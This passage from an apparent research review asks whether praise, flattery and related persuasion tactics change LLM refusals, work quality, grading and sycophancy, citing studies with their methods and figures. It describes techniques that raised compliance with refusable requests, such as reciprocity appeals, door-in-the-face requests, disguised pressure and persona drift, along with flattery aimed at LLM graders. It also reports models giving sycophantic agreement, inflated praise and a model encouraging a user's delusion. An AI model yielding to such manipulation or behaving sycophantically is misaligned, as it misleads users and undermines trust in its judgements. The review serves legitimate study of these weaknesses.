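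On average, the five models followed only the second instruction about 52% of the time with phrases that appealed to rapport, liking and trust, compared with 26% with nonsense text of similar length. The rate was about the same for claims of distress as for rapport, and lower for an authority's endorsement (45%) and an appeal to consistency (39%). It was highest for reciprocity, at 63%, and no higher for social proof than for nonsense.

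This almost reverses part of the Wharton ranking, in which reciprocity came last and social proof third. Part of the reason may be that a model choosing between two harmless instructions has no reason to refuse either, so a friendly phrase only has to make one slightly preferable. The rapport category also mixes praise with other cues. One of its phrases refers to the good working relationship between the user and the model, which isn't a compliment to the model alone. The results show that friendly wording can influence a model's choices, but not how much of that influence comes from praise.

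Flattery worked less well than no particular strategy in an experiment on false facts. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model try to convince another copy of a false statement, for example that a writer had worked in Paris, when the true city was Munich. They gave the persuading copy either no particular strategy or one of eleven, including flattery. In three small open models, the success rates were 20.8%, 34.1% and 65.5% with flattery, and 29.0%, 44.4% and 68.1% without a strategy.

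Flattery may have failed there because it took the place of arguments and left less room for evidence, even invented evidence. The models also wrote the flattery themselves, perhaps clumsily. The result shows that flattery is a poor substitute for whatever these models would otherwise have tried, but not that adding a compliment to a good argument would weaken it.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) also treats flattery as a separate technique, but applies it to LLM judges. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tests refusal in Qwen models, but uses a form of pressure that combines praise with trust and disappointment. The Wharton studies are therefore the main evidence on whether praise alone weakens a refusal.

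It is uncertain how far that evidence applies to other models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a different technique borrowed from human psychology, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Jordan used 60 requests for a negative opinion about a class of institution, and put each to nine models ten times. After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller one 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when Jordan asked for it directly. The same technique lowered compliance from 29.8% to 13.8% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

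The 2026 Wharton study included only one Claude model, Haiku 4.5. If the same technique can help with Opus and backfire with Haiku, the study's 7-point average is weak evidence of how Opus would respond to praise. Praise could even have the opposite effect on Opus.

### When a model identifies the flattery

The models in the 2026 study wrote out their reasoning, which sometimes showed how they had interpreted the compliment. In the liking condition, one model's reasoning included the remark "The user is trying to butter me up". So a reasoning model can, at least occasionally, identify a compliment as a tactic.

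Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they do the opposite of what the user wants and "compliance rates plummet". So the team had to make some of its prompts subtler. For scarcity, it placed the time pressure among dull information so that the pressure wouldn't look artificial.

This fits the ingratiator's dilemma, and it means the 7-point average could combine a larger increase in conversations where the model treated the compliment as sincere with a decrease in those where it treated it as suspect. If researchers adjust their prompts until models stop objecting, their results will apply more to well-disguised persuasion than to the clumsy flattery many users would write.

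One check would be to compare compliance rates between conversations in which the model's reasoning mentions flattery and those in which it doesn't. A lower rate when flattery is mentioned would suggest that noticing it makes the model less likely to comply, but a model might also be more likely to mention flattery when it is already likely to refuse. A stronger test would vary only how obvious the compliment in the prompt is.

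Better detection might explain why praise had a smaller effect in 2026 than in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton reports that newer models seem harder to sway in general, and the average effect of persuasion fell from 39 points to 16. But reasoning alone may not be responsible, because the second study used more serious requests and new prompts as well as newer models, and the team did not run the same models with reasoning switched off.

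### Praise over a long conversation

In both Wharton studies, the compliment came in the same message as the request. Users may praise a model repeatedly over an hour of work before asking for something it would normally refuse. If praise has a cumulative effect, a single-message test would miss it.

There is good evidence that long conversations can change a model's behaviour in other ways. One is persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from its default persona, usually that of a helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

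Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a model's activations to measure how far it drifts from its usual persona. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

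The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for each pairing of model and simulated user. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the models close to their default persona. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models well away from it.

To find out which messages were responsible, the researchers grouped some 15,000 user messages for each model by meaning. Four kinds preceded the least assistant-like replies:

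- Pressing the model to reflect on its own nature.
- Demanding that it describe what its experience is like.
- Asking for creative writing in a particular voice.
- Disclosing emotional distress.

Technical questions, practical how-to questions and requests to edit a text had the opposite effect.

Drift matters for refusals because a model that has left its default persona is more likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B answer an innocent question in the voice of one of the 275 characters, then asked it a harmful one. The less assistant-like the first reply was, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The model also gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though the two characters are about equally far from the assistant.

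Lu and colleagues did not test praise as a cause of drift, and it isn't among the kinds of message they found to cause it. In one of their case studies, though, a user says something close to praise, telling Qwen that it is doing more than matching patterns and that they can feel something else happening. Over the conversation Qwen drifts, and it ends up encouraging the user's delusion of having discovered a new kind of mind. But the user was also pressing Qwen to discuss its own consciousness, which causes drift even without compliments, so it's unclear from this case what the flattering remarks contributed.

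A proper test of praise would run the same long conversation twice, with compliments in one version and equally long neutral remarks in the other, and end both with the same borderline request. The neutral remarks are needed because any earlier exchange can affect compliance. When Jordan first asked a harmless factual question on the same topic, all nine models became less likely to grant the request, by about 18 points on average. A tester who compared a conversation full of praise with a request made without any earlier conversation could mistake this effect for a response to flattery, or miss a real effect of praise because the two cancelled out.

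One of Lu and colleagues' results suggests that early compliments might have little direct effect. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. How assistant-like a reply was therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, and much less on how assistant-like the model had been before. In another case study, a series of ordinary practical questions brought Qwen back from a criminal persona to its usual range, after which it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. If praise works the same way, a compliment from ten messages ago would matter mainly by changing what the user and the model went on to talk about.

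## Does praise change the quality of a model's work or its judgement?

Praise has no consistent effect on the quality of a model's work. In one experiment, GPT-4o improved a text more when users praised the model, but also when they were angry. Lavish flattery before exam questions made two models less accurate and left two others about as accurate as before. Models that grade answers gave wrong solutions very slightly higher marks on average when the solutions contained flattery, although six of the 14 models gave lower marks.

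Quality is harder to measure than refusal. Exam answers can be checked against a key, but essays can't, so researchers ask people or LLM judges to rate them. Those ratings can reflect the raters' preferences, such as a liking for longer texts, rather than differences in quality.

### Revising a public statement

The experiment in *How Human is AI?* most closely resembles how people praise a model at work. American employees with supervisory duties imagined doing public relations for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. They asked GPT-4o for a public statement of about 400 words, then asked it twice to improve the statement. The researchers randomly assigned each person to praise the model by encouraging it to feel proud of its answer, blame it by telling it to feel ashamed, express anger, or stay neutral.

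Four raters then scored how much the statement had improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially).

| Tone of the user's messages | Average improvement | Difference from neutral | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 | +0.86 | Yes |
| Anger | 3.53 | +0.69 | Yes |
| Blame | 3.32 | +0.48 | No |
| Neutral | 2.84 | | |

Praise had a sizeable advantage over a neutral tone, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But anger scored only 0.17 points below praise, a small gap relative to the spread of the scores, so the experiment gives users little reason to prefer praise to anger.

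Praise and anger also give a model opposite feedback on its first draft, so feedback can't easily explain why both helped. But both suggest that the user cares about the result, which might prompt a more thorough rewrite than a neutral request does. Adding a group of users who calmly said that the statement was important would have tested this explanation.

The tones may also have come with different advice. Participants wrote their own messages, and someone trying to sound encouraging might add a useful suggestion, while someone avoiding all emotion might just write "improve this". The result held when the researchers adjusted for message length, but length is a poor measure of how specific the advice was.

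The raters may also have known which statements had followed praise. The researchers describe them as blind to the conditions, but also say that the research assistants checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion, which required reading the messages. The same people may have done both jobs.

The sample was also small. Of 200 participants, the researchers excluded 64 for failing to request a public statement of about 400 words, and the final analysis covers 131 people, or about 33 for each tone. The exclusions probably didn't favour one tone, because they were based on the first request, before participants had expressed any emotion. However, the researchers apparently treated each person's two revisions as independent when comparing tones, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The paper also reports a total of 389 observations, although its counts for the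 two tasks, 268 and 132, add up to 400.

The paper reports a limit of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per session, including both prompts and replies. A single 400-word statement uses more than 500 tokens, so either the paper describes the limit wrongly or the limit cut the revisions short. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an old model, so it can't show how newer ones respond.

In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o for advice on a dilemma. The toy company could warn its customers, which might ruin it and eliminate 200 jobs, or stay silent and put the public at risk. GPT-4o also scored how strongly the advice favoured the public and how strongly it favoured the company, without information about the user's tone. Praise made no significant difference to either score. According to the paper's discussion, praise made the model emphasise moral principles more, but the paper's results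 don't support this.

Its abstract also contradicts its results for the other tones. According to the abstract, anger made the model give less weight to the company, but in the results, anger lowered the score for the public interest from 3.36 to 2.65. Blame made the model give more weight to the public, according to the abstract, but in the results it lowered the score for the company's interests from 1.78 to 1.08. These findings are also uncertain because the overall tests for differences between the four tones narrowly missed statistical significance. The reported spread of scores after blame is impossible for an average of 1.08 on a scale that starts at 1, so the scoring can't have worked quite as the paper describes.

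### Encouragement and effort

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues tested encouragement on a much larger scale. They gave five models 1,305 short tasks, from writing programs to brainstorming interview tips, either alone or after one of ten prefixes. One prefix encouraged the model, while others promised it $1,000, threatened it with punishment or called the task meaningless. Encouragement is close to praise, but a user can encourage a model without judging its abilities. The encouraging prefix never mentioned the task, so it couldn't act as feedback.

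The models rated their own motivation from 1 to 100 before each task. They did the tasks in separate sessions, and GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including effort. The overall performance score was the average of all seven.

| Model | Reported motivation, without and with encouragement | Overall performance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 → 89.3 | 5.77 → 5.69 | 5.83 → 5.97 |
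| GPT-4o mini | 81.1 → 85.4 | 5.65 → 5.58 | 5.70 → 5.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 → 81.0 | 5.28 → 5.12 | 5.49 → 5.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 → 88.1 | 5.11 → 5.10 | 5.28 → 5.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.4 → 84.1 | 5.46 → 5.47 | 5.80 → 5.88 |

Encouragement raised reported motivation in all five models but did not improve overall performance in any of them. Performance fell slightly but significantly in three models and barely changed in the other two. GPT-4o's answers showed more effort, according to the judge, but got a lower overall score.

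The small losses may have little to do with encouragement, because any irrelevant sentence before a task might be slightly distracting. Averaged over the five models, performance was lower with each of the ten prefixes than with none. It was 5.41 with no prefix, 5.34 with encouragement, 5.22 with the promise of money and 4.87 with the threat of punishment. The researchers compared encouragement with no prefix, but comparing it with a neutral sentence of the same length would have shown whether the encouragement itself raised or lowered performance.

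The models tended to perform better on tasks for which they reported more motivation (a correlation of about 0.33). This doesn't show that raising a model's motivation improves its work, because the tasks included physical actions, which a text model can't perform. A model may report little motivation for such a task and do it badly for the same reason. Encouragement changed what the models reported but didn't make them more capable. Similarly, in the Leiden experiment with the dropped pens, compliments made people like the researcher more without making them more helpful.

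Some wording does improve a model's work, however. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven newer models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each model did the same task with two prompts that differed in one respect. Three LLM judges then voted on which text was better, without seeing how the prompts differed. The seven models and four tasks made 28 combinations.

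| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first | Combinations with a clear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong urging to do well, or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Success brings an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |

The experiment in the middle row comes close to testing praise. One prompt ended with a statement that the model was a world-class essayist, translator or other specialist, and the control prompt used "skilled" instead of "world-class". Zhou and Ackerman meant this as an assigned role, but "you are a world-class translator" also praises the model's abilities. The control is unusually good because it has the same length and purpose and differs only in the strength of the compliment.

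The stronger description won 74% of the decided comparisons for essays but only 54% for translations, where the advantage could have been due to chance. Translations leave less room for ambition than essays because the translator has to follow the original text. This suggests that the phrase worked as a label, as in the human experiments where people who were described as kind or expert acted more that way. The model may also have taken the phrase as the standard to aim for. Telling a model that it is a world-class chess player before it writes an essay would help show whether the label has to be relevant or any grand compliment has the same effect.

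The last row casts doubt on another explanation, that models work harder to earn compliments, because they didn't write better even for outcomes they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman first had each model choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and used the choices to rank them. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if its text won a competition. The rankings predicted the models' other choices about 94% of the time, but the models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Plain instructions to do well had a much larger effect.

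The percentages in the table leave out ties, which were common. In the test of preferred outcomes, the judges called more than half of the comparisons a tie. A 61% win rate among decided comparisons therefore doesn't mean that a compliment visibly improves 61% of texts. The judges also tended to prefer longer texts, and urging made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average. But urging also led to more concrete recommendations in those reports and more fluent translations, so length doesn't fully explain the improvement.

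### Flattery before an exam question

Urging a model to do well may produce a more polished essay, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Researchers have still long hoped that emotional wording would improve answers to factual questions. EmotionPrompt (2023), an early technique, adds emotional sentences to prompts, and its developers reported that this improved results on standard tests. More recent work has found smaller and less predictable effects.

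The most direct test of flattery is in *Mind Your Tone*, which used 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of 57 school, university and professional subjects. The researchers put prefixes in different tones before the questions and ran each version ten times on four models. The tone they call "sycophantic" flatters the model. One of its prefixes calls the model the greatest of human inventions, with wisdom and logic "beyond question".

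| Model | No prefix | Polite | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 73.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Flattery had no significant effect on the first two models. It lowered GPT-5-nano's score by about 4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by more than 10, which is 59 fewer correct answers out of 570. Both drops were statistically significant. Flash Lite gave practically the same answers in all ten runs, so the researchers tested its result by counting the questions it got right with one prompt and wrong with the other.

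The flattering prefixes end with a polite request, but politeness can't explain the drop in Flash Lite's accuracy, since the merely polite prefixes left it slightly higher than no prefix did. That leaves the praise itself, or its length and extravagance. The threatening prefixes were also long and extravagant, and they hurt the same two models, so the study doesn't show that the praise itself did the harm. Equally long and extravagant praise of someone else, perhaps whoever wrote the question, would be a better control than no prefix.

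The study also does not show that a modest compliment does any damage. Telling a model that its last answer was clear is very different from telling it that it is never wrong.

Findings about tone have also been unstable. The same researchers had earlier reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. In their newer 50-question test, the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%, so the advantage of rudeness had nearly disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst with no prefix on the 50 questions, but on the larger set it did much worse with flattery and threats than with no prefix. A user who chose a tone for this model based on the small test could have got more wrong answers.

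Zhao, Yang and colleagues' *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested a wider range of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, reading comprehension and social situations. Each question followed a sentence in which the user expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. These sentences described the user's feelings, so even the happy ones didn't test praise. In three open-weight models, accuracy usually changed only slightly. It varied most on the social questions, where someone's feelings are more likely to seem relevant.

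Stronger wording made little further difference on the medical questions, and sentences written by people produced the same general pattern as those written by GPT-4o. These results make it less likely that the effects were small only because the sentences were too mild or artificial.

Results on individual questions can change even when the average barely does. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose which emotion to express before each question, and this gave more reliable gains than leaving emotion out or using a fixed one. Praise might likewise help with some questions and hurt with others, but unless users can tell which are which, they have no reason to expect a compliment to improve the next answer.

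### Flattering a judge

Language models now grade people's work, so a student or a company might flatter one hoping for a better mark. *Can You Trick the Grader?* tested this with wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers took up to 100 problems from each of six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. They then added persuasive wording to the solutions and asked 14 LLM judges to score them from 0 to 5. The mathematics was the same with and without the persuasion, so a fair judge would have given both versions the same score.

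Flattery was one of seven techniques. The paper's main results cover four judges and six collections of problems, or 24 cases per technique. Flattery raised the average score in 16 of those cases, by an average of 1.21%.

That figure makes flattery look more effective than it was, because it leaves out the cases where scores stayed the same or fell. Suppose a meaningless sentence raises scores by 1% in half of the cases and lowers them by 1% in the other half. The average among the successes would be a 1% increase, although the sentence has no overall effect. The last column of this table instead averages the published changes over all 24 cases.

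| Technique | Cases in which scores rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency ("you scored similar work highly") | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity (effort that deserves a fair return) | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity (the solution suits a logical model) | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority (an expert checked it) | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
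| Majority (most people agree) | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity (done under hard conditions) | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Overall, flattery changed scores by about a hundredth of a point on the five-point scale. Appeals to the majority and to pity lowered scores on average, although they seem to help if one looks only at the successes.

Averaged over the six collections, flattery raised the scores given by eight judges and lowered those given by six. The largest increases, of just over 3.5%, were in the two smallest models, with about a billion parameters each. GPT-4o scored flattering solutions about 1% lower on average, and Llama 3.1 8B scored them 3% lower. The paper's conclusion that all the judges are vulnerable to persuasion therefore doesn't hold for flattery, though it may hold for the seven techniques taken together.

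Even these changes are hard to attribute to praise. One version told the judge that its "sharp analytical skills" would catch the logic in the solution, which compliments the judge but also claims that the solution is logical. A judge that raised its score might have been responding to that claim. The researchers also compared the flattering solutions with solutions that had nothing added, so they can't rule out that any extra sentence would affect the score.

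Flattery appeared to have more effect when combined with another technique. In one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, an appeal to consistency raised scores by about 2.4% on average and flattery raised them by 1.1%, but the two together raised them by 5.5%. This is consistent with praise amplifying other kinds of pressure, though flattery may not be special in this way. Other pairs of techniques also raised scores by more than their separate effects added together, and the paper gives results only for the ten most effective pairs.

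Models that judge which of two solutions is better may also be swayed by flattery. When the researchers added persuasion to one solution in each pair, that solution won more often with six of the seven techniques. Pity was the exception, so flattery must have helped, but the paper gives no figure for it.

The researchers also tried warning the judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The warning partly reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but did little against others, such as reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language often appeared in the explanation.

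These tests provide almost no evidence about protection against flattery, though. The researchers ran them on Qwen 2.5 14B with a single collection of problems, where flattery had raised scores by only 0.1%, so there was hardly any effect for a warning to remove. All 14 judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better or worse at ignoring compliments.

### Flattery and false facts

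Flattery has done even less to make models accept false statements. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, where one copy of a model tried to mislead another, flattery worked less often in three small models and GPT-4o than when the persuader had no assigned strategy. Averaged over all the facts tested, GPT-4o accepted the false version about 19% of the time with no assigned strategy and about 7% of the time with flattery.

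The result was fairly consistent across subjects. The researchers sorted about 1,900 facts into four groups: people, geography, culture and everyday life. With four models, that gives 16 comparisons. Flattery did worse than using no strategy in 14 of them, equally well in one and better in one.

The persuader had instructions to praise the listener excessively, to lower its guard, and then introduce the false information. Clear, rhythmic and memorable language worked much better than this flattery, with success rates 20, 19 and 11 percentage points higher in the three small models. A listener that had learned to distrust flatterers might have been suspicious of such heavy praise, but the experiment doesn't show that suspicion caused flattery's weaker results.

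The comparison with no strategy is also imperfect, because models often flattered without being told to. GPT-4o sorted the messages from persuaders with no assigned strategy by their main tactic, and classed 11% of Llama's as flattery, 12% of its own, 26% of Qwen's and 29% of Falcon's. The experiment therefore compared compulsory flattery with a mixture of tactics that already included some flattery. If flattery does put listeners off, persuaders that never flattered might have been even more successful.

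Ju and colleagues then trained the three small models on examples of messages that had succeeded and failed. When Llama was told to flatter, its success rate at persuading rose from 21% before the training to 34% after it, higher than the 30% it achieved when it was assigned no strategy after training. The researchers think it had learned to mix in the strengths of other strategies. If so, the compliments may have contributed little to the improvement. Qwen and Falcon still did worse with flattery than without an assigned strategy. When free to choose their own tactics, all three models flattered less after the training, and Falcon's share of flattering messages fell from 29% to 18%.

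## Is giving way to praise the same as agreeing with the user?

A model that drops a refusal after a compliment and a model that agrees with a user's wrong sum both seem to please the user. One explanation is that training gives models a general tendency to please users, which makes them agree with false claims, flatter users and yield to praise. Another is that these are separate behaviors that look alike but need separate tests and fixes.

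The question matters to developers because they already test whether models agree with false claims and train them not to. If all three behaviours come from one trait, that training should also make models less likely to give way to praise. If the behaviours are separate, a model could pass all those tests and still give way to praise.

### Signs of a single trait

Friendlier models and friendlier conversations tend to produce more agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer became more likely to go along with users' stated beliefs, an extra effect of about 3.4 percentage points. The training targeted the models' tone, not their opinions. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on one set of topics 93% of the time when the prompt sounded like a chat with a friend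 and 5% with a neutral prompt.

A model's character also affects its sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering a model with a ready-made direction for a general role could reduce sycophancy about as well as using a direction made specifically to reduce it. That makes sense if sycophancy is part of a broader personality.

But the link between friendliness and agreement varies by model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters who differed in agreeableness and measured how sycophantic each character was. The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, about zero in Qwen 3 0.6B and −0.29 in Yi 6B.

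*SyPS* reports that, in its experiments, a model's sycophancy under a neutral prompt was distinct from its sensitivity to social cues. If both came from a single trait, the most sycophantic models should also be the easiest to sway with such cues. A test that measures only sycophancy under a neutral prompt could therefore miss that a model gives way to praise.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

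*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, gives the most detailed evidence that sycophancy consists of separate habits. It compares three behaviours. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats this answer shows sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model repeats it, the agreement is justified. A model that calls the user brilliant shows sycophantic praise, whichever answer it gives. The paper covers only praise from the model to the user, not praise of the model.

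A model might repeat a false claim because it can't produce the right answer, so the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and for which it gave the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other. They also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user brilliant for a simple subtraction would be unwarranted.

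The researchers then found an internal direction for each behaviour by averaging and subtracting activations. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for justified and sycophantic agreement had a similarity of 0.99, but by layer 25 this had fallen to 0.07. The model apparently represents agreement in general first and separates true claims from false ones later. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both, with a similarity below 0.2 in every layer.

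Steering along one direction could still change the other behaviours, even if the directions differ, so the researchers steered the models along each one and measured all three behaviours. In each cell below, the first figure is the average change in the targeted behaviour, and the second is the average of the largest change in either of the other two, both in percentage points.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering justified agreement | Steering praise |
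|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The side effects are small in both Qwen models. In Llama, steering praise changed one of the other behaviours by 7.9 points, more than steering sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement itself. Praise still changed about five times as much as that other behaviour, but the behaviours are less separate in Llama than the paper's title suggests.

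The way the researchers measured praise is a bigger limitation. They had the steered model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier decided whether the result was praise. This doesn't show whether a model steered towards agreement would write more compliments in an ordinary reply. The researchers also found the praise direction using compliments they had inserted themselves, so the direction may represent the presence of a compliment in the text better than whatever leads a model to write one.

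Steering doesn't always separate behaviours this clearly. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steering along a direction meant to reduce sycophantic agreement also reduced agreement with correct statements of fact from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction found from mixed examples can change several behaviours at once, even if a model represents them separately. This would explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole.

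Training can also reduce one form of sycophancy much more than another. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained five models to keep their position under pressure. Afterwards, they were 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to back down when a user questioned their answer. On questions of opinion, the training didn't help when the pressure came from the user's emotional investment. Praise appeals to feeling more than to authority or evidence, so such training may not help models resist it.

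### A shared core with different branches

The two hypotheses could each be partly right. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had Gemma 2 9B play characters who agree with people out of warmth, a wish for approval or a fear of conflict. Each character faced the same 948 situations, in which someone used social pressure to get them to go along with something.

An LLM judge choosing among these three characters and two honest ones identified the right one from their replies only 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated the three kinds of agreement perfectly. All three shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components. This looks like a general tendency to accommodate people that takes different forms in different social settings.

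Perfect separation is weak evidence that the model has three distinct motives, because each character came with different written instructions, which the activations would reflect anyway. The researchers could still separate the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy in situations without those instructions, but those situations differed in wording, so this doesn't prove distinct motives either.

Flattery and appeals to status produced the highest sycophancy scores of any kind of pressure. This is one of the few results in this literature that concern receiving praise, although the person praised is a character in a story. In one situation, a doctor praises a patient who has unspoken worries about her treatment. Some characters thank him warmly and keep quiet about their worries, while the honest ones raise them.

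However, the scores may exaggerate the effect. They average six measures, including complimentary language, and people normally answer a compliment with something pleasant. A character could therefore score higher after flattery just by being gracious. A measure of how often the characters kept quiet about a problem, regardless of their tone, would be more informative.

### Where models overpraise and where they agree

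If agreement and praise come from the same trait, they should become more common in the same situations. *Sycophantic Praise*, also by Vennemeyer and colleagues, measured how often models overpraise users in different subjects. Like the steering study, it covers only praise that models give, not praise that they receive. It counts praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the user's contribution deserves, given what one would expect of that person:

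excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

It is reasonable to congratulate a five-year-old on a simple sum, but not an engineer. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies by this standard.

| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics questions | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry questions | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Profound-sounding nonsense | 26.2% | 25.0% |

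An automated version of the measure showed the same pattern in a larger test. On moral reasoning, it detected excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude's replies, 53.9% of GPT-5.4's and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Across all subjects, the rates ranged from 12.0% for Claude to 32.3% for DeepSeek.

These rates depend on whose standards one uses. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which replies were excessive. But the difference between subjects is too large for this disagreement to explain.

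The models' praise also depended only weakly on merit. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's exchanges into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved, users in the top group deserved nearly 200 times as much as those in the bottom group but received only about four times as much. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message made excessive praise more common in all four models tested, raising it from 20.4% to 37.7% in Qwen3 30B.

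Agreement also depends heavily on the subject. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), users pressed eight recent models to accept a wrong answer or endorse an opinion. By the end of a four-turn conversation, the models had given in on 1.3% of simple facts, 29.7% of hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of personal choices. Like overpraise, agreement was rare where an answer was easy to check and common on questions of personal judgement. But the models endorsed the user's side on contested policies only 13.1% of the time, so they don't always agree when a question has no correct answer.

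Giving way to praise can resemble agreeing with the user without both coming from the same eagerness to please. Much of the agreement on the reasoning problems came from models not knowing the answer. Models gave in on 35.5% of the hard puzzles they couldn't solve but only 3.5% of those they could. Two of the models stopped giving in on these puzzles altogether when Yang and colleagues let them reason at length.

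The user's tactics made almost no difference. A statistical model of which AI models gave in, and when, scored 0.523 on a measure of fit. Leaving out the type of question lowered that score by 0.485, while leaving out the tactic lowered it by 0.009. Simply repeating the wrong answer worked 15.0% of the time, and emotional appeals worked slightly less often. None of the 13 conditions included praise for the AI, so praise might be an exception.

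These results suggest that agreeing with a user is different from yielding to praise. A model may accept a false claim because it can't check it, and better reasoning can fix that. But a compliment before a harmful request doesn't make the request any harder to recognise as harmful, so greater skill at logic puzzles may not stop a model from giving in.

### Making a model less sycophantic

Wang and colleagues changed models' sycophancy and then checked their refusals, which none of these comparisons does. They used the base versions of three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

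The researchers first looked for sycophancy inside each model. Each model answered 1,400 prompts twice, once when told to be sycophantic and once when told to be independent. The prompts included bad plans, false premises, biased judgements and harmful requests. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, and picked the feature that differed most on average between the two sets of answers.

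Steering confirmed that this feature influenced behaviour. In the smallest model, adding the feature's direction made 87.7% of previously independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting it made 57.4% of previously sycophantic answers objective.

The researchers next fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further, on a small set of 2,000 examples. Half were sycophantic answers and half were ordinary ones. They trained one version of each model without steering, and steered other versions along the sycophancy direction *v*, with strength β, throughout the training.

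Adding sycophancy during training sounds like a way to get a more sycophantic model, but it can have the opposite effect. Suppose the model needs a push of 10 units along *v* to produce the sycophantic answers. If the researchers supply 5 of them, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, need to supply only the other 5. The researchers then remove their 5, and the finished model is left with half the push it would otherwise have learned. In practice, the weights also resist change, so the researchers' simplified account predicts a reduction of

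β × *f* / (*f* + *r*)

where *f* is how strongly training pulls the model towards the examples and *r* is how strongly the weights resist. The technique, known as preventative steering, comes from work on persona vectors, which are internal directions for character traits.

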